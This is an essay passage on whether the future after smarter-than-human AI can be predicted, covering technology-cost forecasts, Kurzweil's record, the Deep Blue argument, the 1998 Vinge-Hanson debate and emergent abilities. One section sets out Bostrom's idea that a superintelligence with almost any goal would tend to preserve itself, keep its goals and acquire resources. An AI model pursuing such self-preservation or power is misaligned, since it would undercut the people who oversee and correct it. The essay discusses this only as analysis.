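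The table repeats the calculation for 5 and 20 years and for transistors, whose cost fell by about 39% a year in the same data set (K = 0.24, m = 37). It also shows how many years the technology would take to improve by each factor at its average rate.

| Years ahead | Solar price per watt, with 95% band | Solar: factor each way | Solar: equivalent in years | Transistors: factor each way | Transistors: equivalent in years |
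|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 ($0.19 to $1.28) | 2.6 | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 10 | $0.30 ($0.07 to $1.29) | 4.3 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | $0.11 ($0.01 to $1.12) | 10 | 23 | 37 | 7 |

Transistor prices are much harder to forecast than solar panel prices, but it is much easier to forecast when transistors will reach a given price. A 20-year forecast of transistor prices could be wrong by a factor of 37, but they fall so fast that this is only about seven years of progress. The solar forecast could be off by 23 years, longer than the forecast period. Transistors improved unusually steadily, though. The same calculation gives 13 years for DRAM memory chips, which improved almost as quickly but less regularly.

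Kurzweil's own curve followed the same pattern. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century computers in 2001 predicted that computing power per dollar would grow about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. His 2024 book reports 11,200-fold growth, which took about 18 years at the doubling time he gives. If both figures measure the same thing, he overestimated growth by a factor of about 20. But his formula reaches 11,200-fold in 2019, so hardware was only about four years late. An error that small over nearly two decades gives his predicted dates some credibility.

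So forecasters can give "fairly exact dates" for the price of a fast-improving technology a decade or two ahead. There are two reasons not to extend this to Yudkowsky's example of 2099.

One limitation is how the technologies were selected. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and left out 13 that had shown no clear improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which got much more expensive. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a forecaster in 1960 wouldn't have known which group nuclear power belonged in. For several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

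Forecasts also become less certain the further ahead they look. For transistors, a forecast made in 2007 for 2099 would have an error band of a factor of about 130,000 in either direction, equivalent to 24 years of progress. Even this range assumes that future shocks will be like past ones. The main tests only covered forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Both research teams also pointed to evidence that computing has improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, and Farmer and Lafond suggested that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. The data include sudden changes of trend, and the forecasts still performed well enough on average. But humans did all the research behind these curves, so the curves provide no evidence of how a trend changes when smarter minds take it over.

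### From the curve to the product

The strong claim is that we can predict when technologies will arrive, and most people care about the price of a transistor only because of what they can do with it. Kurzweil made many forecasts about products and their uses, so we can check whether these can be predicted as well as prices.

In the late 1990s Kurzweil made 147 predictions for 2009. In 2010 he counted 115 of them as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86%. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, independent volunteers judged 42% of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

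Many of the predictions were vague, which explains part of the gap. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as correct because people clipped small music players to their blouses and carried phones in their pockets. A charitable grader might agree, but a stricter one would require computers built into the clothing or jewelry itself.

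He was also lenient about dates, classing some predictions as essentially correct because they were only a few years away from coming true. He argued that his book's forecasts were for decades, not exact years. One prediction was a telephone that translates speech. None was on sale in June 2009, but by December such apps were popular on several kinds of phone. Calling that a failure would be petty, but the strong claim is about dates, so a score that counts late predictions as correct can't support it.

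Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse than those he made at the same time for 2009. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 34 volunteers graded 105 of them, judging 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest. The graders and statements were different from those for 2009, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the drop in accuracy is large. Neither exercise scored another forecaster on the same questions, though most people would probably have done worse.

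He was especially wrong about virtual reality. He expected phone calls in 2019 to include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, so realistic that people couldn't tell whether someone was in the room, and convincing artificial touch to be widely available. Computing power per dollar was at most a few years behind his curve, so slow hardware can't be the main explanation. The products also needed good displays, ways of simulating touch and customers who wanted to wear the equipment, none of which his curve measured.

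### Dates for AI

AI experts have recently made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of them, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that its typical expert expects much less progress than recent benchmark scores suggest. This is evidence against the experts' forecasts, but it doesn't support the strong claim either, because informed people would not be so far off over a few years if AI progress were easy to date in advance.

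Longer-range forecasts are still unsettled. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the same institute reported a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. In July 2026, the Metaculus median was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a weaker version. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the institute requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasts also change. If the Metaculus consensus Kurzweil cited was for the weaker version, it is now about two years later than the earliest date it reached, 2026.

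A forecaster could instead extrapolate a measure of AI performance, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete or an index of their benchmark scores. This is closer to the question than the price of chips, but to predict when a machine will be able to run a research laboratory, the forecaster also has to know what score such a machine would get, and nobody has yet seen one. Nagy and colleagues similarly point out that no single number captures how good a hardware technology is, and that even the meaning of the unit can change, since a transistor on a modern chip does a different job from one sold separately decades ago.

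In 2001 Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware as powerful as a brain would be "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level machines. He thought errors in his estimate of the brain's power hardly mattered, because even an error of orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a few years. If hardware power doubles every year, a tenfold error does shift them by only about three years. But the range of estimates at Vinge's 1992 workshop equaled 35 years of hardware progress, five times the error in the 20-year transistor forecast.

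## Must a future shaped by smarter minds be unpredictable?

Forecasters have been bad at predicting when AI will arrive, but with more data they might improve. The strong event horizon claim, which we can call a total horizon, is that no amount of data would help them predict anything beyond the threshold. The milder claim, a partial horizon, is that people can predict some features of the world beyond it but not others.

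Yudkowsky (2007) gives one argument for the total horizon, the one about Deep Blue, and it takes him three sentences. With the missing steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play that move yourself, and you would play as well as Deep Blue.
2. You can't play as well as Deep Blue.
3. So you can't always predict its next move.
4. For the same reason, you can't always predict the decisions of a mind that is smarter than you at everything.
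5. After the threshold, such minds will make the decisions that shape the future.
6. So you can't predict anything about the future after the threshold.

The chess part (steps 1 to 3) is sound. You could predict Deep Blue's moves by asking a second copy of it, but then you and the copy would together play at Deep Blue's level, which is the claim in step 1. Step 4 is a fair extension. Step 5 is less certain, since smarter minds might leave much of the world alone, but we can accept it for now.

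The conclusion still doesn't follow. "You can't always predict its next move" is compatible with predicting many of its moves. When Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, even a beginner can predict it. More importantly, steps 1 to 4 are about decisions, while step 6 is about all their consequences. LessWrong's *event horizon thesis*, a short reference entry, repeats the argument with a superintelligence in place of Deep Blue but concedes that it "does not rule out all predictions".

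### Unknown moves, known result

Chess organizations rate players with the Elo system, which calculates a player's strength from past results. If the stronger player leads by D rating points, their expected score in one game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

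Suppose a club player rated 1,600 plays chess against a master rated 2,400. The club player can be almost certain of losing. If he tries to guess the master's moves and has a one in three chance of getting each right, his chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game is about one in 12 billion billion. Even if he had a nine in ten chance on each move, he would guess them all only about 1.5% of the time.

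As the gap in strength between two players widens, the moves become harder to predict but the winner becomes easier to predict, especially over a longer match. If we ignore draws, a player with a 400-point rating lead wins more than half the games in a ten-game match about 99.9% of the time.

A year after he wrote about the three schools, Yudkowsky adopted this view himself. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), he wrote that he can't predict where a superior player will move against him, but he can predict that the player will win. The more a move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. A reader pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is just as surprising, but each surprise then makes you more confident that you will win. So a surprising move is a bad sign only if you already have reason to think your opponent is skilled.

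Yudkowsky also imagined a machine that imitates Garry Kasparov. For every position, he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to play each possible move, and the machine picks a move at random with those probabilities. This makes him exactly as unsure of the machine's next move as of Kasparov's, but he expects the machine to play much worse. He can't tell which of the less likely moves are terrible, so he gives all of them a small chance, and sooner or later the machine plays one that Kasparov never would. His guesses about single moves are the same for both players, so his confidence that Kasparov will win comes instead from knowing that Kasparov picks his moves in order to win.

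### Knowing what the smarter mind wants

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would try to work out the best move and expect it from either man. His beliefs about them differ only when they play each other, because he then puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. This forecast is vague because it covers a vast number of positions, but the game can prove it wrong.

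His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict where the trip will end, even without knowing where it starts. To do so, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough, and knows the city well enough. If the friend has secretly arranged a farewell party across town, a passenger who is just as confident will be wrong.

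The same holds for systems without intelligence. One of his readers compared this to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on tomorrow, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the room will be at about 20°C. Anything that keeps correcting its course towards a target is easier to predict at the target than on the way there. This is only true if it is strong enough to reach the target, which a small heater in a very cold winter is not.

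Another reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole at the bottom, although no intelligence guides it. But you can work out where the pinball will finish from the odds at every bumper, without knowing what anyone wants. If you do the same with Yudkowsky's odds for Kasparov's moves, you predict the result for the machine that blunders, not for Kasparov.

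*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, the explanatory website Yudkowsky co-founded, applies this to Deep Blue itself. Deep Blue's programmers had to give up foreseeing its exact moves by intuition in order to make it superhuman at chess. But they still knew the criterion by which it chose its moves, because they had written it. The idea is named after Vinge, who had suggested that a writer can't fully portray a character much smarter than himself. It also explains why his event horizon need not make the future wholly unpredictable.

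Chess is easier to predict than the world after the threshold in three ways. Everyone knows the goal, the rules sort every finished game into a win, a loss or a draw, and the players have ratings based on past results. When Deep Blue played Kasparov, only the ratings were missing. Kasparov beat an earlier version of the machine 4–2 in 1996 and lost to the improved one 3½–2½ the following year. Before the second match, everyone knew its goal, but nobody could be sure that it would succeed. Like the improved Deep Blue, the first mind smarter than any human will have no record against an opponent of its own class.

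Outside chess, a single rating may also be the wrong measure. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 human judgments across 79 kinds of task. Participants saw how a language model or a person had answered one question and predicted whether the same model or person would answer another correctly. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged what the models could do. These models were not smarter than the participants in any general sense, so the study doesn't test the event horizon. It does show that great capability is weaker evidence of success for a mind with uneven abilities than for a chess player.

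### The 1998 exchange on unknowability

Most of these points had come up ten years earlier, in the discussion of Vinge's ideas that Hanson organized. The criticism surprised Vinge. People usually told him that machines would never equal human minds, but the commentators in 1998 mostly accepted that machines would, and attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that predicting something doesn't require certainty, only giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who read the polls could see that he very probably would. By this standard, the total horizon is a remarkable claim, because it means that nobody can say one outcome is even slightly more likely than another. Another commentator,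 Mitchell Porter, closed the discussion by joking that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity "by the expedient of listing various possibilities and flipping a coin", a method nobody could improve on if the horizon were total.

Nielsen thought that we could begin by excluding futures that physics or mathematics forbids:

- If a signal could travel faster than light, people could use it to send messages into the past. There is no evidence that this can happen and there are good reasons to think it can't, so even a superhuman mind will very probably have to wait for its signals.
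- In 1982, researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They needed no new physics for this, only facts about quantum mechanics that had been familiar since the 1920s. So people can find limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be.
- Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A superhuman mind could still solve small cases, but even moderately large ones would take more time and memory than it could get.

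Vinge had once suggested that every goal humans can state and objectively measure might be achievable after the singularity. These examples impressed him, and he now agreed that some clear goals are not achievable.

Taken literally, the claim that a future shaped by smarter minds is "absolutely unpredictable" is false, because one well-founded prediction refutes it, and we can predict that nothing in that future will travel faster than light. But physical limits like this, or the rule against copying quantum states, don't tell us whether humans will still be alive in 2099. Nielsen was himself unsure whether anyone could say much about that future's social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even in the present world.

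Bostrom was bolder, predicting that a superintelligence would expand into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economics to explain part of their behavior. He also thought that forecasters might learn much more by studying the people who build the first superintelligence. Unless the builders made a serious mistake, it would have the values they chose for it and the technology to rearrange the world to suit those values. The future would then contain a fairly small number of "tracks", one for each set of values the builders might plausibly have, and history would stay on whichever track it entered.

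This is the airport argument on a cosmic scale, and the same condition applies. Bostrom saw two further limits to prediction. We may know the goal but be unable to work out what achieving it would look like. For example, nobody knows what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure. We may also know what the world will look like but have no idea how it would feel to live there. In that sense, he conceded, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

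Vinge compared humans trying to understand smarter minds to goldfish trying to understand humans, and Hanson thought the comparison was wrong. Vinge had assumed, in effect, that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that nobody can understand a mind much higher on it. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything. Humans can, and they also have sciences about minds. He gave the example of quantum computers, about which people had learned a great deal after only a few years of serious work. Groups of people can also understand and manage systems that are too complicated for any one of them. He thought the future would perhaps be a little harder to predict than usual, but not impossible.

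Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view, and he had moved towards it over the previous five or ten years. Only a small part of human thought is conscious, and he could now imagine a superhuman whose conscious thought was no deeper than ours but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because far more was happening unconsciously. Such a creature might seem fairly familiar. Vinge's intuition still favored the strong version of the claim.

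Hanson's argument is good, but it is mainly about what humans could understand if someone explained it to them, and a prediction has to be made before any explanation. After a game, a grandmaster can explain a winning combination until an amateur understands every move, even though the amateur could not have predicted it. So humans might be able to understand everything a superhuman mind does and still predict very little of it.

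Hal Finney, a computer programmer, found a better test of the analogy in the post that opens the selection from the discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Since insects don't understand anything, he wrote, we should ask instead whether the rough model of the world in a butterfly's instincts still works when humans are part of that world. Often it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people trying to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have done well living with us. If superhuman minds are to us as we are to insects, we should still be able to predict some simple things about them.

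Finney is right that some predictions survive even this enormous gap, but the example also shows which ones are likely to fail. A louse's instincts serve it well on a warm scalp but don't prepare it for medicated shampoo. The human plans that matter most to insects are those made specifically about them, and an insect's model of the world doesn't include such plans.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, illustrated how much the predictability of a future depends on the question being asked. He imagined human beings dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities. A science fiction writer would have no idea how to set a story there, but an economist might observe "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

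By then, Vinge had restated his position to say that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) found this hard to object to and was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He then pressed Vinge on how soon and how fast the change would come, but gave up nine days later, complaining in a message included in Finney and colleagues' selection that Vinge was not willing to defend his opinions on these questions.

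The new wording makes unknowability a matter of degree and shifts the claim to understanding, which is different from prediction. People predicted eclipses for centuries without knowing why they happen, and meteorologists who understand storms very well can't say where one will be in a month. The core claim of the event horizon school roughly describes a future that is much harder to understand than the past. Vinge had therefore withdrawn from the strong claim to the core one, at least in what he was willing to defend.

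Vinge didn't hold this position consistently. In *Singularity* (1998), he wrote that the form of the world after the singularity was "not at all specified or restricted" by his two points. But in the same message he said that he regarded some scenarios as more likely than others, which is a prediction by Nielsen's standard. He had also told Hanson that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death. That can only be true if some of the speculation has a chance of being right.

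Ten years later, Vinge told an interviewer that he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) published the conversation after his death. In it, he returned to the goldfish, which could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon, but he thought the point might be moot if humans grew smarter along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended "to ride that curve" and expected to see quite clearly what was going on. For Moravec, the horizon would keep receding as he approached it. That doesn't help someone who stays behind, or anyone who has to decide now how to build the first smarter-than-human mind.

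### A proof about exact decisions

The Deep Blue argument has since returned as a proof. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published it in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defined unpredictability as our inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He then argued by contradiction:

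1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

If we accept step 3, the proof shows that no person can predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person might still predict nearly all of them. For example, someone could predict 99% of a chess champion's moves but keep losing because they were badly wrong about the rest, which would be consistent with the proof.

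Step 3 also depends on speed. A person who needed a year to work out what the superintelligence decides in a second would make the same decisions without being as smart. The proof therefore doesn't rule out slow prediction, though slow predictions would usually come too late to be useful.

The argument also doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Its four steps apply equally to you and the best chess player in your town, who is better than you and whose moves you therefore can't always predict. You can still predict quite a lot about a game against that player, including who will win. So an argument of this form can't establish a total horizon. If it could, there would be one between you and everyone who is better than you at anything.

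Yampolskiy defined unpredictability as the inability to predict a smarter system's specific actions, even when its goals are known. He added that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. His proof generalizes the chess part of the 2007 argument but adds no support for the step from unpredictable decisions to unpredictable results.

### When nobody is sure of the goals

In the airport example, the passenger knows what the driver wants. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want.

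First, if programmers can give a system a particular goal and ensure that the goal doesn't change, we can predict that the system will pursue it, and greater intelligence will only make the system better at this. Second, a digital mind made by copying a human brain in detail may have the original's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Third, we can predict some of a mind's behavior even if we know very little about its final goal. A mind with almost any goal will usually do better if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals, becomes smarter, improves its technology and acquires resources.

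In 1998, Bostrom relied on design and treated a superintelligence with unintended values as the result of a serious mistake. In 2014, he devoted much of a book to how easily such a mistake could happen. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, we can't infer a mind's goals from its intelligence.

A simple formula shows what the routes contribute. The probability of a result is

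P(result) = the sum, over all goals the mind might have, of P(goal) × P(result | goal).

Design and inheritance help by concentrating the probability on one goal or a few similar ones. The steps that are useful for almost any goal help in a different way, because P(result | goal) is then high in nearly every row, and it hardly matters how likely each row is. Here is an example with invented numbers:

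| The mind's final goal | Probability of the goal | Chance that it builds many more computers | Chance that it ends most human disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending disease | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Proving theorems | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Getting approval from its users | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The chance of many more computers is 0.88, and the chance of an end to most disease is 0.51. Suppose the forecaster was wrong about the goals, and the right probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The chance of many more computers then falls only slightly, to 0.84, while the chance of an end to most disease falls much further, to 0.17.

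If a superintelligence's goals are unknown, design and inheritance no longer help, and people can still predict mostly its means. They might reasonably expect it to collect energy and computing power but have no idea what it will use them for. The horizon is then partial, but what people can't predict includes nearly everything they care about.

Even the predictions about means are less secure than they look. Nielsen pointed out in 1998 that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Very intelligent beings may not want to extend their power, and may want things that don't bring them into competition with us. Bostrom can answer that power is useful for most goals, whether or not anyone wants it for its own sake. But this answer is weaker for a goal that a mind can achieve completely with what it already has.

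The other difficulty is that acquiring resources is a step towards a result, and the Deep Blue argument does apply to steps. In chess, keeping your queen is useful in almost any position, so a weak player will predict that a strong one won't give it away. That's usually correct, but now and then the strong player sacrifices the queen and wins, having seen something the weak player hasn't. A forecaster who knows the goal can be wrong about every step and still be right about where things end up, but one who doesn't know it has only the steps to go on.

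## Does a prediction horizon conflict with the other two claims?

A total horizon undermines both of the other strong claims. If nobody can predict anything about the world after the threshold, nobody has a good reason to extend Moore's law to 2099 or to expect a rapid ascent to superintelligence.

### What a total horizon excludes

The strong claim of accelerating change is partly about what people can predict, so it contradicts a total horizon if it is applied to the period after the threshold. The strong intelligence explosion claim is compatible with a total horizon because it is only about what will happen, and the loop could run away even if nobody could foresee it.

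An intelligence explosion and a total prediction horizon could both be real, but nobody could reasonably believe in both. The sentence "There is milk in the fridge, and nobody has any reason to think so" has the same problem. It could be true, but any good reason to believe the first half would make the second half false. Any good argument that the self-improvement loop will run away is likewise a counterexample to the total horizon, because it justifies a prediction.

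Yudkowsky puts the horizon at the first smarter-than-human mind. Starting it later, when the ascent reaches superintelligence, could avoid the conflict by leaving the ascent itself open to forecasts, but it would depart from his wording. The Deep Blue argument doesn't support a later start either, since it applies to any gap in ability, however small. And if you think slightly smarter minds would leave the future partly visible, you have already accepted a partial horizon.

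Anyone who accepts a total horizon also has to give up the core claim of the Event Horizon school itself. In his 2007 text for MIRI, Yudkowsky words that claim as a prediction that the future will be "weirder by far than most science fiction". If nobody can predict anything about what smarter minds will do, nobody can predict that the future will be weird, because those minds might want the world to stay exactly as they found it.

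The core claim of the intelligence explosion has the same problem. Yudkowsky says it is a "good bet" that people with brain-computer interfaces would use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces, but a total horizon would rule out any such prediction about what smarter minds will do.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a futurist text that includes unpredictability in its definition of the singularity, defends combining a prediction horizon with the other two claims. It argues that we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas we can't now conceive, and expect profound changes, without knowing what they will be. This is reasonable, but only if the horizon is partial, because expecting profound changes is already a prediction.

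Someone who expects a strange future purely out of ignorance can still predict at least some things about it, so their horizon isn't total. They might reason that strange futures may far outnumber familiar ones, so a person with no idea which one will happen should expect a strange one. This kind of ignorance about individual outcomes still allows predictions about overall counts. If every sequence of 1,000 coin flips is equally likely, you know nothing about the 500th flip, but you can be 99.8% sure that there will be between 450 and 550 heads. A person could keep the total horizon by refusing to give any odds, but they would then have no grounds for expecting the future to be strange.

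### Forecasts that stop at the threshold

A prediction horizon doesn't affect forecasts about the time before the threshold, including forecasts of when the threshold will be reached. People, helped by machines less capable than themselves, do all the work that leads up to the first smarter-than-human mind. Vinge could therefore use a hardware curve to date the threshold and still call what came after it unknowable. These two claims would have been consistent even if he had believed in a total horizon.

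The strong claim of accelerating change also conflicts less with a prediction horizon than Yudkowsky's verdict suggests. His wording of the claim mentions only one milestone, the creation of AI. If that means the first AI smarter than humans, someone who believes in a total horizon can accept a forecast of its date and object only to forecasts for later dates.

Such a believer can also look for signs that the threshold is near. In his 1998 replies, Vinge suggested several:

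- The most effective research organizations would stop suffering from shortages of scientists and engineers.
- Unemployment caused by technology would persist, instead of ending when people moved to jobs in new sectors.
- Programmers would begin to get good performance from very powerful hardware with methods closer to biology than to engineering.

He also said that if large software projects kept failing however good the hardware became, that might be a sign that no singularity was coming.

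In practice, though, a total horizon damages forecasts for any year by which the threshold might already have passed. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a certain chip will cost less than $10 in 2040, provided that no smarter-than-human mind exists by then. The overall probability is

P(under $10) = P(no threshold by 2040) × 0.9 + P(threshold by 2040) × q,

where q is the chance of such a price in a world with smarter minds. Under a total horizon, nobody can say anything about q, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the threshold will come before 2040, the overall probability could be anything from 45% to 95%. For a similar forecast about 2099, with a 90% chance that the threshold comes first, the range is 9% to 99%, which is almost useless.

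A prediction horizon does not rule out a forecast made on the condition that no smarter-than-human mind exists by the forecast date. People who extend Moore's law to 2099 can keep their figure if they add this condition, but few would want to, since they usually expect such minds much sooner.

### Computing in 2099 under a partial horizon

If the horizon is partial, some things are easier to forecast than others, and physical limits are the easiest. Sandberg points out that civilization can't expand faster than light, so the volume of space it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. If smarter minds appear in 2040 and launch probes at once, no probe can be more than 59 light years away in 2099. The same limit means that an economy that depends on material resources can't grow exponentially forever. After 1,000 years of expansion at the speed of light, doubling the volume would take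 another 260 years.

He also gives a limit on information, the Bekenstein bound, which is about 10⁴³ bits for a system with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one meter. In 2007, a hard disk weighing a little under a kilogram could hold about 10¹³ bits. If storage doubled every 18 months, a disk of the same weight would hold about 10³¹ bits in 2099, far below the limit. So physics doesn't rule out the Moore's law forecast, but it doesn't support it either, because it would also allow no progress at all or a trillion times as much storage.

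Inventions and decisions are the hardest things to predict. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover later, because anyone who could would already have made the discovery. Human science has therefore always had a prediction horizon, but smarter minds make prediction harder. Experts can often guess what kind of solution human inventors will find, such as a better battery, because they know what other experts are trying. After the threshold, forecasters may not even know which problems the inventors are working on.

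Computing per dollar is an aggregate, a single number that results from a great many inventions and decisions. Aggregates are often predictable because errors about the parts cancel out. Suppose n improvements each have an uncertain size with standard deviation σ, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of their average is

σ × √(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)).

With 10,000 independent improvements (ρ = 0), the average is 100 times less uncertain than a single improvement. With ρ = 0.1, it is only about three times less uncertain, and adding more improvements barely reduces the uncertainty further.

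Today, many companies and thousands of engineers work on chips, and when one approach fails, somebody else is usually trying another. After the threshold, copies of a single AI system might do most of the research. They would share the same blind spots, and one decision could move them all to a different project. Overall progress would then be about as hard to predict as that decision. If many different minds competed, their errors would be more likely to cancel out, and economics might also help with prediction, as Bostrom expected.

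There might also be no dollars in 2099. A forecast of the price per unit of computing assumes that people or machines will still buy and sell computing, which is a prediction about institutions. A forecast of the total amount of computing would avoid this problem.

The extrapolation to 2099 is therefore compatible with a partial horizon but not with a total one. A forecaster facing a partial horizon might reasonably expect much more computing in 2099 than today, because computers are useful for most goals. But to predict a specific number from an old curve, the forecaster also needs a reason to believe that whatever kept the curve smooth will still operate after the threshold.

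### A smooth curve with surprising details

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how the language models of 2020 and 2021 improved smoothly in aggregate, though the details were surprising. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. When developers increased computing power, data and model size together, the loss fell along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The fit held over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations.

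Some specific abilities followed no such line. For model sizes, the paper counts parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters | 8% at 13 billion, 80% at 175 billion |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
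| Writing short programs (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion, after very little progress over the previous hundredfold increase | 13% at 138 billion |

Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than on average for a season. One task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance over all text changes slowly. Ganguli and colleagues added that nobody may know about an ability until someone happens to ask for it. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

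Later models add three-digit numbers without difficulty, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret these earlier results. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they meant that a model performs no better than chance on a task until it reaches a certain scale, and then does much better. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, reports that they listed 137 examples.

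The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the suddenness might come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose the answer to an addition problem has three digits, and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. If the test gives credit only when all three are right, the expected score is p³. When p rises from 20% to 43% and then to 93%, the score rises from 0.8% to 8% and then to 80%, which is close to what GPT-3 did. The score would have jumped even though accuracy on each digit grew fairly steadily.

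Several groups have since found jumps that don't disappear with a smoother score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored multiple-choice tests by the probability a model gave to the right answer, and by the Brier score, which is based on the squared errors of all the probabilities. On both measures, and on ordinary accuracy, models began to improve only after their loss fell below a certain level.

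Forecasters can predict the loss, so once they know the loss at which an ability appears, they can predict when the next model will have it. For a new ability, however, they learn that loss only after some model has reached it.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On addition problems longer than those in their training, the models' scores fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, and a continuous measure also showed clusters. So whether a particular model learns a skill may depend partly on luck, and a forecaster might know the odds without being able to predict the result. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reported that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped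 at the same time. That study used small models, so it is weak evidence about large ones.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers offer an explanation that doesn't depend on scoring. They attribute the apparent jumps to predictable improvements in following instructions and in learning from examples in the prompt. A model that could already do part of a task may start to do well on the test because it has become better at using the instructions and examples it is given.

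By 2026 nobody had settled the dispute. All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that this depends on what the measure shows about mastery of the task. Someone who wants a sum done correctly has little use for two correct digits out of three, so for that person the jump is real. Researchers are also looking for earlier warnings. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes work on changes inside a model that come before a sudden transition.

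The event horizon claim depends less on whether the jumps are real than on whether anyone could have predicted them. If accuracy on individual digits was rising smoothly, someone who tracked it could have predicted the jump in addition. But they would first have had to think of testing addition, and nobody can track every task a model might one day perform.

So a smooth aggregate can exist alongside surprising details, as a partial horizon requires, and the surprises don't require a superhuman mind. But aggregates may not stay smooth after the threshold. The loss was predictable while human developers trained ever larger models in much the same way, and smarter minds might replace that method.

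### A horizon without an explosion, and an explosion without a horizon

Sandberg lists the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion as separate meanings of "singularity", and either could happen without the other. Weaker players couldn't predict Deep Blue's moves, although it never improved its own design. Its programmers improved it between the two matches against Kasparov. The Deep Blue argument depends on a gap in ability, whether or not that gap is growing.

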